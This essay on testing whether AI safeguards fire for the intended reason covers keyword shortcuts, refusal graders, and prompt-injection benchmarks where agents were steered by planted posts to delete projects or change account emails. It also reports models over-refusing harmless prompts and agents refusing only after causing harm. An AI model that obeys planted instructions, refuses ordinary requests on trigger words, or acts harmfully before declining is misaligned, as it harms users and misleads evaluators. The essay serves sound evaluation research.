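# Verifying that a safeguard fires for the intended reason and not by accident

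## What it means for a safeguard to fire for the intended reason

An AI safeguard is anything that stops or declines an unsafe request or action. Companies that offer chatbots and software agents usually test their safeguards before release by sending a batch of dangerous requests and counting how many get stopped. A safeguard can do well on such a test for a reason its designers didn't intend. For instance, it may react to one alarming word that happens to appear in every dangerous request in the batch. Its score would be the same as if it worked as intended, but it would later miss dangerous requests that lack the word and stop harmless ones that contain it.

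Safeguards come in three main kinds. A trained refusal comes from the language model itself, as when a chatbot's training leads it to decline a request for pipe bomb instructions. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. A homework app for children might use one to check every message. A policy engine is software that checks an action against explicit written rules. For example, if a shop's customer-service agent tries to issue a $900 refund, the engine denies it under a rule that caps refunds at $500.

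Ordinary tests of these safeguards record little beyond the decision. For trained refusals, the usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) hand-sorted answers to the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in *XSTest* into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. These categories give more detail than a plain count, but they still describe only what the model did. Testers of guard models compare the guard's labels with the correct ones and often report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of harmful items caught. For a policy engine, the whole record may be the word "deny", which doesn't show whether the engine denied the refund because of the cap or because no rule allowed refunds at all.

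### A definition by edits

The intended reason for a safeguard to fire is the property named in its written purpose, such as harmful intent or the breach of a specific rule. As a workable definition, a safeguard fires for that reason if it would still fire when incidental features of the input change but the harm remains, and would stop firing when the harm is removed but those features stay. For example, the refund engine should deny $900 whatever the customer's name is, and should approve $400 for the same customer.

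*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the first half of this definition. Let Z stand for whatever should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of zero probability. A guard that blocks everything meets this condition for any Z, because its output never changes, so only the second half of the definition rules it out. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) supports the same point in practice. It reports that guard models often rely too heavily on keywords, and that reducing this reliance is not enough unless the guard also learns to use the features its designers intended.

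Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, similarly judge an explanation of model behaviour by whether it helps predict what the model will do on edited inputs. If misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. They measured each edit over 30 responses because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. For the same reason, saying that a chatbot's safeguard "still fires" after an edit has to mean that it fires about as often as before.

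Two imaginary guards illustrate the definition. The harm guard fires when a user asks for help hurting someone, and the word guard fires when a request contains the word "kill". One of the contrasts that Röttger and colleagues built by minimal edits, between "kill a person" and "kill a Python process", distinguishes the two guards. Programmers say "kill a process" to mean stopping a running program, so the harm guard fires only on the request about a person, while the word guard fires on both.

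Suppose a tester gathers harmful requests that all contain "kill" and harmless requests that never do. A guard that blocks harmful requests and a guard that blocks any request containing "kill" will both get a perfect score. Adding more requests of the same kind, even ten times as many, won't help, because the two guards agree on all of them. To tell the guards apart, the tester needs a harmful request without "kill" or a harmless request that contains it.

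A guard can therefore be accurate without firing for the intended reason, because accuracy is measured only on the requests that testers collected, while the definition also covers requests they never wrote. A guard may also respond only to signs of harm and still misjudge hard cases. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 18 guard models for a verdict and the passage that supported it. The best of them at citing evidence, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, reached an F1 score of 88.27% on its verdicts about prompts but 11.68% on matching the passages that annotators had marked. This does not prove that the model relied on the wrong cues, since a guard could respond to the right words and be bad at quoting them, and most of the evidence was marked by other language models, not people. Still, the verdict score alone provides almost no information about why the guard fired.

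Several features of a prompt can each be enough to make a guard fire. "How do I kill a person?" contains both a harmful request and the word "kill", and a guard might fire on either. Such a guard still fires if a tester removes the word but keeps the harm, or removes the harm but keeps the word. A tester who made both edits and checked only whether the decision changed would conclude that neither feature mattered, when each was sufficient by itself. A guard can also be designed to fire only when both features are present.

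| Request | Harm guard | Word guard | Guard that fires on either | Guard that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| How do I kill a Python process? | silent | fires | fires | silent |
| How do I poison my neighbour? | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| How do I restart a Python process? | silent | silent | silent | silent |

The tester's flawed set held only requests like those in the top and bottom rows, where all four guards agree. The definition distinguishes between them. The guard that fires on either feature still fires when the word is removed, as it should, but it also still fires when the harm is removed. The guard that needs both features doesn't fire on the programmers' requests, but it misses the poisoner's. There is probably no clean answer to whether the either-feature guard fired on the murder request "because of"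 the harm. A tester doesn't need one, and can instead check what the guard does when each feature appears alone.

People use context to grow more confident in a judgement, so *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, counts an incidental feature as harmful only when it is enough on its own to trigger the decision. For example, a bird feeder was enough for one classifier to label pictures of bees as "hummingbird". By this standard, the word "kill" may make a safeguard more likely to fire, but the word alone should not be enough to trigger it.

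### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

This worry predates computers. In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic for German crowds by tapping out answers with a hoof, and in 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the posture and faces of people who knew the answer. Critics later objected that, although Pfungst had made Hans fail by removing the cue, he never managed to draw wrong answers from the horse by producing the cue on purpose.

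In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers that scored very well on a standard photo collection. They mapped which parts of each picture contributed to the classification "horse". One classifier relied on the horse and rider, while the other relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text crediting the photo. Nobody had noticed the tags among nearly 10,000 images. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture sharply weakened the "horse" classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

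McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a similar fault in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. A model can get this right merely by checking that every word of the conclusion appears in the premise. The same shortcut gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Training did little to discourage the shortcut, since 2,158 examples in the training data fit it and only 261 contradicted it. All four models scored well on the ordinary test. On cases built so that the shortcut or one of two close relatives fails, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, when guessing would have given 50%. Scores that far below chance are more informative than scores near chance, because they show that the models were consistently wrong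 in the direction the shortcut predicts.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. The term can also refer to the cue behind the rule, an unintended feature that predicts the correct label in the data but does not make the label correct. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners, so the network learned to classify by position. A rule based on shape, a rule that counts white pixels (the moons were smaller) and a rule based on position would all pass a test on the same kind of picture, so the test score cannot show which rule the network learned.

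Röttger and colleagues tested how chatbots responded to safe prompts. Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, fully refused 38% of them when it ran with its original system prompt, Meta's standing instructions to the model. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Llama 2 lectured one user who asked where to buy a can of coke. The researchers attributed this pattern to "lexical overfitting", meaning oversensitivity to certain words or phrases.

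### Intended by whom

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". For a safeguard, whoever wrote down its purpose decides. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a manual page for the cloud company's guardrail product, describes a filter that a bank might use to keep its assistant away from investment advice. One of the sample phrases to block is "Should I invest in gold?" The question is harmless, but a filter that blocks it still fires for the intended reason, because the purpose names a topic and the question belongs to that topic. Someone who thinks the block is too strict disagrees with the bank's policy rather than with how the filter applied it.

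AWS also warns customers not to use topic filters to catch individual words, and offers a separate word filter for that. A word filter set to "invest" works as intended when it blocks the sentence "How much time should I invest in learning Spanish?", but a topic filter for investment advice would be blocking it in error. The imaginary word guard would likewise work as intended if it were used as a word filter, but it is mistaken for a detector of harm.

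Testers need to write down a safeguard's purpose before the test begins, because otherwise they can find a respectable reason for nearly any refusal afterwards. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an essay from the research organisation TAIRC, recommends that evaluators specify the expected behaviour for each test case in advance, and notes that it will vary with the user's role and the institution's policy.

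### Whether the reason matters at all

The view that only outcomes matter has a serious defence in medicine, and it implies that a safeguard's reasons for firing are unimportant if it stops the right things. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that doctors' own decisions rest on a mixture of anecdote, association and causal knowledge, and are less explicable than people like to believe. On this account, repeatedly validating a system's results should take priority over explaining how it works. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* gives this position and its rival their usual names, the "Validation View" and the "Explanation View".

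Good evidence supports London's side. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested many image models and found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data, though the link was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a set of tissue slides. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that removing a shortcut can raise the error rate on some test populations and lower it on others, even when the legitimate features carry all the information needed. A hospital or a weapons laboratory might also sensibly accept a crude guard that blocks too much.

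Models that perform equally well on test data can behave very differently on other inputs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that language models with similar ordinary test scores ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on cases where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem when models are put to use in medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and other fields. On safety, Anthropic reported in 2026 that one form of training reduced a model's measured rate of harmful actions as an agent but did not improve its results on separate automated audits.

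In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then went through identical training on chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first favoured cheaper items in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. A test confined to cheese would presumably have missed the difference.

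Much of the disagreement goes away because the definition by edits is itself about outcomes. It specifies the right decisions on inputs where harm appears without the features that usually accompany it, or those features appear without harm. Anyone who tests outcomes on those inputs is already checking the reason. Whether results on such inputs predict a safeguard's errors in use, beyond what its ordinary score predicts, is still an empirical question. Veitch and colleagues prove only that if nothing shifts except the incidental association, and some further assumptions hold, the invariant predictor that does best in training is also the best invariant predictor in the new setting. It may still do worse than a predictor that uses the shortcut, for as long as the shortcut holds.

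Safeguards also face people who deliberately try to evade them, unlike the classifiers of satellite and wildlife pictures in the study by Miller and colleagues. A person who discovers that a guard depends on the word "kill" can write "poison" instead. For this reason, results from medicine and image recognition probably make the outcomes-only view look stronger than it is.

A fair trial of the view that only outcomes matter would take guards with equal ordinary scores and first measure how far each relies on a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) does this by collecting cases where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, then checking whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often there than when the cue is absent. The guards would then go into service, and reviewers would label samples of what each one blocked and let through, including attempts to get around it. If the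 guards that rely on shortcuts make no more mistakes than the others, the outcomes-only view is right and testing for reasons is wasted effort. If they make more, the shortcut test would have revealed a fault before release that the ordinary score missed.

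## Refusals and safe outcomes that no safety judgement produced

Some safe scores have even less to do with harm than those produced by a guard that fires on the word "kill" in a request. They come from a broken tool, an agent that couldn't find the right button, or a grader that mistook an ordinary sentence for a refusal. These cases enter the results because many evaluations count a run as safe whenever nothing harmful happened.

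A refusal evaluation can record a better score even though nothing has judged the request to be harmful. This can happen at any of the evaluation's four steps: the tester sends a harmful prompt, the model responds, a grader labels the response, and the tester reports the share of refusals. Suppose the prompt asks how to build a pipe bomb. A translation tool might garble it before it reaches the model, which then replies that it can't make sense of the question. A model that receives the prompt intact might not know the answer, or might hit its length limit before it gets to anything dangerous. The grader might label a response that opens "I can't stress enough how important gloves are" as a refusal because of its first two words. The tester might count crashed runs as safe.

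### How graders recognise a refusal

According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), testers commonly use one of three graders to detect refusals: a search for set phrases, a small classifier trained to spot refusals, or a general language model instructed to act as judge. Phrase search takes the least computation. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was, often while playing a persona. They counted any response that began with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or something similar as a refusal. They list five ways a model might decline: it says it can't do the task, can't adopt the persona, lacks context, or finds the content inappropriate, or it gives only a general apology. Only the objection to the content is clearly a safety judgement, but the phrase search counts all five together.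 The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was counted as refusing 87.36% of the offensiveness tasks, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of those responses were objections to the content.

How reliably a refusal phrase indicates a refusal also depends on where it appears. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a hand check of 67 responses that a filter had flagged as refusals. The filter was right about 63. The other four were substantive answers with a refusal phrase somewhere in the middle. All 54 flagged responses that opened with such a phrase were real refusals.

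Some researchers measure how likely the model is to start with a refusal phrase, without reading the response. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, would begin with "I can't". They compared this proxy with labels for the model's full responses to 11,000 prompts. The proxy covered about 88% of the refusals, and the rest took some other form. On a balanced sample, its AUROC was 0.764.

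AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is here the probability that a randomly chosen prompt the model refused scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt it answered. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, so at 0.764 the proxy puts about 24 in every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. This is compatible with the 88%, which describes only how refusals are worded, because AUROC also depends on how much probability the model gives "I can't" on prompts that it goes on to answer. The phrase is therefore a mediocre predictor of whether this model will refuse, although it describes the wording of its refusals well.

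Rubrics for language-model judges can err differently, by counting an empty or irrelevant response as a refusal. The judge's instructions in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) define a direct refusal to include responses that offer alternatives without addressing the request. That is sensible for the harmless prompts in that study, since the user got no answer. On harmful prompts, the same rule would reward a model that had only lost track of the request. The filter in *Refusal Is Not Scored* also had a rule for responses under 50 characters that would count a blank reply as a refusal, although it flagged no response for length alone. Habibi and colleagues use a better rubric for safety testing. It counts an incorrect answer as compliance, and a model that gives a wrong bomb recipe has still tried to help.

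In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a language model used as a judge agreed with human labels on 248 of 250 responses, and both disagreements were about whether a refusal was partial or full. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier check in which searching for stock refusal phrases came close to the judgements of three human annotators, and adds that this method is easier to reproduce than a commercial judge. The paper also notes that models without chat training don't reliably produce the stock phrases the method depends on.

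*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared phrase search with an automatic judge on 42 models that had been edited to stop refusing. On the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of each response, the two methods differed by only 0.5 percentage points when averaged over all the models. For individual models, the gap averaged 7.0 points and could go in either direction. Agreement on single responses, measured by kappa (0 at chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the edited ones. Kappa between two language-model judges was 0.82. A phrase list that works on one model may thus fail on a modified copy that phrases its responses differently, and comparing averages across models wouldn't reveal this.

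An agent can act before it refuses, so even a real refusal can be poor evidence that a run was safe. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) put coding agents into simulated software projects and inspected the state of each project afterwards. In 9.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful runs, the model declined only after it had done the damage, which they call a "late refusal". A grader that read only the final message would have scored those runs as safe.

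### Agents that obey the attacker and then fail

The clearest measurements of safety through inability come from tests of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent will read. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and the forum Reddit. A well-meaning user asks the agent for something simple, such as a comment on a post. An attacker who can only write posts, issues and comments has left a message telling the agent to do something else first, such as deleting the user's project or changing the account's email address. The benchmark has 84 cases, which combine 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two ways of writing the message.

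WASP scores each case in stages. A language-model judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the attack diverted it from the user's task. A fixed rule then checks the final state of the site to see whether the attacker got what they wanted. Another rule checks whether the user did, because an agent that stops at once would otherwise look perfectly secure. These are the results for agents without an added warning in their instructions:

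| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading pages through tools | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with annotated screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |

GPT-4o-mini followed the planted instructions in more than half of the cases but never completed the attacker's goal, so reporting only completed attacks would make it look perfectly safe. It also failed at most of its user's tasks. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", and their reading of GPT-4o's runs supports the phrase. GPT-4o's first action after encountering the planted message served the attacker nearly half the time, but it then often clicked on unrelated parts of the page while still reasoning about the attacker's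 goal. Incompetence doesn't explain every failed attack, because the agent sometimes abandoned the attack and returned to the user's task.

The analysis excludes o1 running in a different piece of control software, because o1 didn't format its actions as that software required and so couldn't do even basic tasks. An agent that can't issue a valid click is hard to hijack, so including this combination would probably have made it look very secure in the table.

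Phone agents show the same problem. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 moments from real phone use when the next tap matters, such as when a payment page appears though the user only asked to download a song. They sorted each response into a safe action, an unsafe action, or a failure to do anything useful. AutoGLM, the weakest of their eight agents at ordinary tasks, was harmless 90.5% of the time, but it chose the safe action only 19.0% of the time and did nothing useful the other 71.5%. When the researchers removed the screenshots in a further experiment on 200 cases, useless responses rose from 35.3% to 77.0% and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so the agents appeared safer by the usual measure.

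### Whether stronger agents have lost this protection

If agents were not capable enough to cause harm, harm should rise as they become more capable, unless their judgement also improves. Results from 2026 include cases where harm rose and cases where judgement improved too.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) studies coding agents that act in the physical world. With GPT-6 Astra, attacks succeeded 72.22% of the time at low reasoning effort, 75.00% at medium and 94.29% at high. No model in the study refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, so refusals can't explain the lower success rate at low effort.

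Hu and colleagues found a similar change between two versions of one model. DeepSeek-V3 was incapable in 26.1% of runs and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 13.8%. The harmful share of capable runs rose from 72.4% to 79.6%, so the harmful share of all runs rose from about 54% to about 69%. If the harmful share of capable runs had stayed at 72.4%, the drop in incapability would have raised the overall figure to about 62%. By this rough estimate, greater capability accounts for a little over half of the increase, and worse behaviour in capable runs accounts for the rest.

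Other comparisons show capable agents whose safety can't be explained by a lack of ability. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs every risky task with a harmless twin. In the same coding tool, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both passed 92.0% of the twins, but Opus 4.6 caused harm on 52.8% of the risky tasks that counted and Opus 4.8 on 20.9%. In another tool, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 97.2% of the twins, but their harm rates were 24.3% and 63.6%. In *It's a TRAP!* (2025), GPT-5 completed 89% of ordinary web tasks and fell for 13% of attacks, while DeepSeek-R1 completed 67% and fell for 43%.

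The phone study helps reconcile these findings. Across its eight agents, skill at ordinary tasks correlated at 0.906 with the ability to do anything relevant at a risky moment, but at only 0.239 with choosing safely once the agent did act. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. Greater ability reliably removes the accidental protection, and whether anything replaces it depends on the model. Some accidental protection survives in current products. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested web attacks through Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, and 38 to 40 of 44 attacks took effect. The few differences between the agents came from execution failures that also disrupted legitimate tasks, and there was no sign that the agents were picking out malicious requests.

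### Misread requests and interrupted runs

An agent can also be safe because it never took in the dangerous content. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted instructions worked on an open model called OSS-120B 30.9% of the time, against about 66% for GPT-5.2. OSS-120B scored better despite its weaker safety training because it could hold less text at once and missed some of the planted content. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect that depends on where the attack is placed. Each time the researchers moved the planted instruction one turn later, three or four more of their 20 scenarios ended before the agent reached it.

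Translation can have the same effect. When Tang and colleagues translated the user's instruction but left the screens in Chinese, the rate of useless responses changed by −0.7 to +9.5 percentage points, depending on the agent. On a safety test translated into many languages, a model might therefore score best in the languages it understands least.

Before crediting a safe outcome to the model's judgement, the tester needs to check that the model received and understood the request. For an agent, the tester can search the log to confirm that the planted text reached the model. For a chatbot, the tester can ask in a separate conversation what the prompt is requesting. If the model can't identify the request, its failure to help shows little about its judgement. The tester also needs to check for garbled output. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals under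 settings that make a model's word choice more random, and counted a refusal as preserved only if it was still coherent.

Crashes and timeouts are easier to detect, since the software usually records them. In *COPEX* (2026), 25 trials, or 0.7%, ended in an error at the model's provider before the agent had done anything. Errors at that rate hardly affect the results for an agent that falls for half of all attacks, but they matter for the most resistant agents, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which has an attack success rate of 0.5% in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Broken tools cause a subtler problem, because an agent may sensibly stop when one fails. The agents in *AgentAbstain* (2026) held back considerably more often when a critical tool had failed than when the action itself was high-stakes. A test environment with unreliable tools could therefore produce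 a lot of caution unrelated to danger.

Feng and colleagues rerun any attempt that exceeds its time limit, and give no safety credit when the evidence about harm is missing. Testers should treat truncated responses the same way. Howard and colleagues capped responses at 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, and a model might apologise in its first sentence but comply after the cut-off. The cut-off can also change a grader's results. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, phrase search roughly matched the judge on the first 100 tokens but counted 8.4 points more refusals than the judge on full responses. Testers can record which responses hit the limit and rerun them with a higher one.

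### Taking a 95% safe rate apart

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 harmful tasks and the agent completes 50 of them. The company reports that the agent was safe 95% of the time. A tester then reads the logs and labels each run by where it stopped.

| What happened | Runs | Counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Refused because of the harm | 420 | yes |
| Tried to do the task and failed | 310 | yes |
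| Misread the request | 120 | yes |
| Stopped by a timeout or tool error | 100 | yes |
| Completed the harmful task | 50 | no |

The misread and interrupted runs provide no evidence either way, so excluding them leaves 780. The agent refused in 420 of those and attempted the harmful task in the other 360, or 46%. It finished only 50 of these attempts because it was bad at the work.

Logs don't always show whether an unfinished attack was a successful defence or a capability failure, because an agent may just stop without explanation. Testing the agent on a harmless task of equal difficulty helps distinguish the two. *Harness Matters* (2026), by Wu, Chen and colleagues, pairs attacks with such tasks. If the attack is to post a biased statement on a forum, the paired task is to post a positive statement on the same forum. An unfinished attack counts as a successful defence if the agent can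 complete the paired task, and as a capability failure if it can't. Feng and colleagues are stricter and require the agent to pass the harmless task four times out of four.

Even with a strict twin, success on the harmless version shows only that the agent could have done the harmful task. An agent that passed the twin, but was hijacked in the attack and then clicked the wrong button, would still get credit for a defence. Scoring by stages, as WASP does, catches this case because the log shows the agent starting on the attacker's goal. An agent that fails the twin may lack the skill or may be refusing a harmless request, and Feng and colleagues say that their label doesn't distinguish the two. A clear refusal doesn't prove that the agent was responding to the harm either, since it may have reacted to a single word or recognised that it was in a test.

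The 5% harm rate is still the right estimate of present exposure for a company that will use only this agent on only these tasks. The labels matter when the agent or the tasks change. If the next version has the same judgement but finishes whatever it starts, it will complete 360 of the 1,000 tasks, and the safe rate will drop from 95% to 64%. If it also understands every request, never times out, and attempts the recovered tasks as often as the others, the safe rate will be about 54%.

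## Paired tests that change one feature at a time

Even after a tester has set aside crashes, misread requests and failed attempts, some of the remaining refusals may be reactions to a single word. A paired test can reveal these refusals. The tester writes two inputs that differ in one feature, gives both to the safeguard and checks whether the decision changes.

The definition by edits requires two kinds of change. One removes the harm but keeps similar wording, as when "kill a person" becomes "kill a Python process". The other keeps the harm but changes the wording, as when "How do I kill my neighbour?" becomes "What can I put in my neighbour's tea so that he never wakes up?" Testers need both because a guard that blocks everything passes the second test, and a guard that fires only on harmful requests containing "kill" passes the first.

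Testers also need a control edit, an irrelevant change of about the same length, because almost any edit can change a close decision. Röttger and colleagues found that tiny changes to a prompt could switch a model between refusing and complying. Suppose that replacing "kill" changes 12 decisions in 100, and the control edit, replacing "neighbour" with "landlord", changes 10. Then the word "kill" hardly matters, although without the control the 12 changes would have looked like evidence that the guard was reacting to that word.

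A model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another, even when the prompt hasn't changed. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models several thousand harmless or debatable prompts from public test sets, then repeated each refused prompt four times. The share that drew both refusals and answers ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who runs each half of a pair only once will wrongly attribute some of this variation to the edit.

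### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose a tester collects 400 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, with an alarming word in half of each group. One safeguard detects harm, another detects the word, and each is wrong 5% of the time.

| 100 prompts of each kind | Blocked by the harm-reading guard | Blocked by the word-reading guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful, without the word | 95 | 5 |
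| Harmless, with the word | 5 | 95 |
| Harmless, without the word | 5 | 5 |

The usual test includes only the top and bottom rows. On those rows, both guards block 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and allow 95 of the 100 harmless ones, so both score 95%. On all four rows, the harm-reading guard classifies 380 of the 400 prompts correctly, which is still 95%. The word-reading guard classifies only 200 correctly, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

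The effect of harm is the difference in block rate between harmful and harmless prompts when the word stays the same. For the harm-reading guard, that is 95 − 5 = 90 percentage points, with or without the word. The effect of the word is the difference in block rate between prompts with and without it when the harm stays the same. For this guard, that is 95 − 95 = 0 among harmful prompts and 5 − 5 = 0 among harmless ones. For the word-reading guard, the effect of harm is 0 and the effect of the word is 90. The usual test also shows a 90-point difference for each guard, but its two rows differ in both features, so the tester can't tell which feature caused it.

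Averaging the effects can hide a fault. Reading down the table, a guard that fires on either feature would block 95, 95, 95 and 5 prompts, and a guard that needs both would block 95, 5, 5 and 5. Both guards have average harm and word effects of 45 points and an accuracy of 72.5%. But the first blocks harmless prompts that contain the word, while the second misses harmful prompts that don't, so testers should publish all four block rates.

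*RefusalBench* (2026), a test that uses biology prompts, ranks models by a version of the harm effect called Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. Dual-use prompts ask for knowledge that could serve either research or a weapon. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the edit changes the decision. It should be close to 100% when the edit removes the harm, and close to the control edit's rate when it changes only surface features.

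A decision can also flip the wrong way, with the guard blocking the harmless half of a pair and allowing the harmful half. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) handles this with two measures over N pairs, each made up of one harmful and one harmless input:

- flip rate = (pairs where the two decisions differ) / N
- correct flip rate = (pairs where both decisions are right) / N

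The gap between them is the share of pairs that flipped backwards.

Block rates alone don't determine the flip rate, so testers have to record results pair by pair. The harm-reading guard blocks 95 of 100 harmful requests when they contain the word and 95 when they don't. If it missed the same five requests in both wordings, no decision flipped. If it missed five in one wording and a different five in the other, ten decisions flipped.

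McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the pairs whose decision changed and checks whether the changes lean in one direction. Let b be the number of pairs that the guard blocked only before the edit, and c the number it blocked only after. If the edit had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and (b − c)² / (b + c) would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With b = 30 and c = 10, the result is 400 / 40 = 10, which is strong evidence that the edit made the guard more lenient. When only a few decisions change, the tester can calculate the exact probability from a binomial distribution with equal odds.

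*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) illustrates this with small samples. Between two test conditions, the number of valid items that GPT-6-Luna flagged rose from 3 of 18 to 13 of 18. Ten items became flagged and none became unflagged. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all ten going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. Correcting for the number of comparisons in the study raises this to 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Anyone who tests dozens of suspicious words on a safeguard needs the same correction, because a few will appear to matter by chance.

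The same model rejected 10 of 18 flawed items in one condition and 11 of 18 in the other, but its decision flipped on 11 of the 18 items, six in one direction and five in the other. McNemar's test gave p = 1 because the flips were split almost evenly between the two directions. A tester needs the flip rate to see how often decisions change, and McNemar's test to check whether the changes favor one direction more than chance would explain.

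When no decision flips, testers can still estimate an upper limit on the true flip rate, p. If the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 pairs without a flip, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. After 25 pairs, the limit is about 11%. The rule applies only to pairs like the ones tested, and 300 pairs made by putting different names into ten templates carry little more information than ten pairs. Jordan likewise found that precision depended on the number of different requests rather than on how often each one ran.

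### XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest around ten guesses about what triggers false refusals, and wrote 25 safe prompts for each. Some prompts contain a word with a second, harmless meaning. Others use figures of speech such as "kill time", mention harmless targets such as weeds, or ask about events in video games, definitions of crimes, or private facts about fictional characters. Most safe prompts have their own unsafe partner, but in the discrimination and privacy groups two safe prompts share one.

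Sorting the results by prompt type shows which kinds of safe prompts a model wrongly refuses. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in a safe context, such as one about building a weapon in Minecraft, but only three of the 25 about public figures and institutions. GPT-4 refused few safe prompts overall, but it fully refused 52% of those about fictional characters' private details.

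XSTest mostly covers the two rows of the four-way table that contain the alarming word. Those rows are enough to expose a guard that reacts to the word alone. But a guard that fires only when a request is harmful and also contains the word would score very well on XSTest and still answer the question about the neighbour's tea. A tester has to add harmful requests in mild language to catch this second guard.

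To build *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one five ways to make it safe. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless, and 80,000 prompts passed. About 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused make up a hard subset. The researchers also added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

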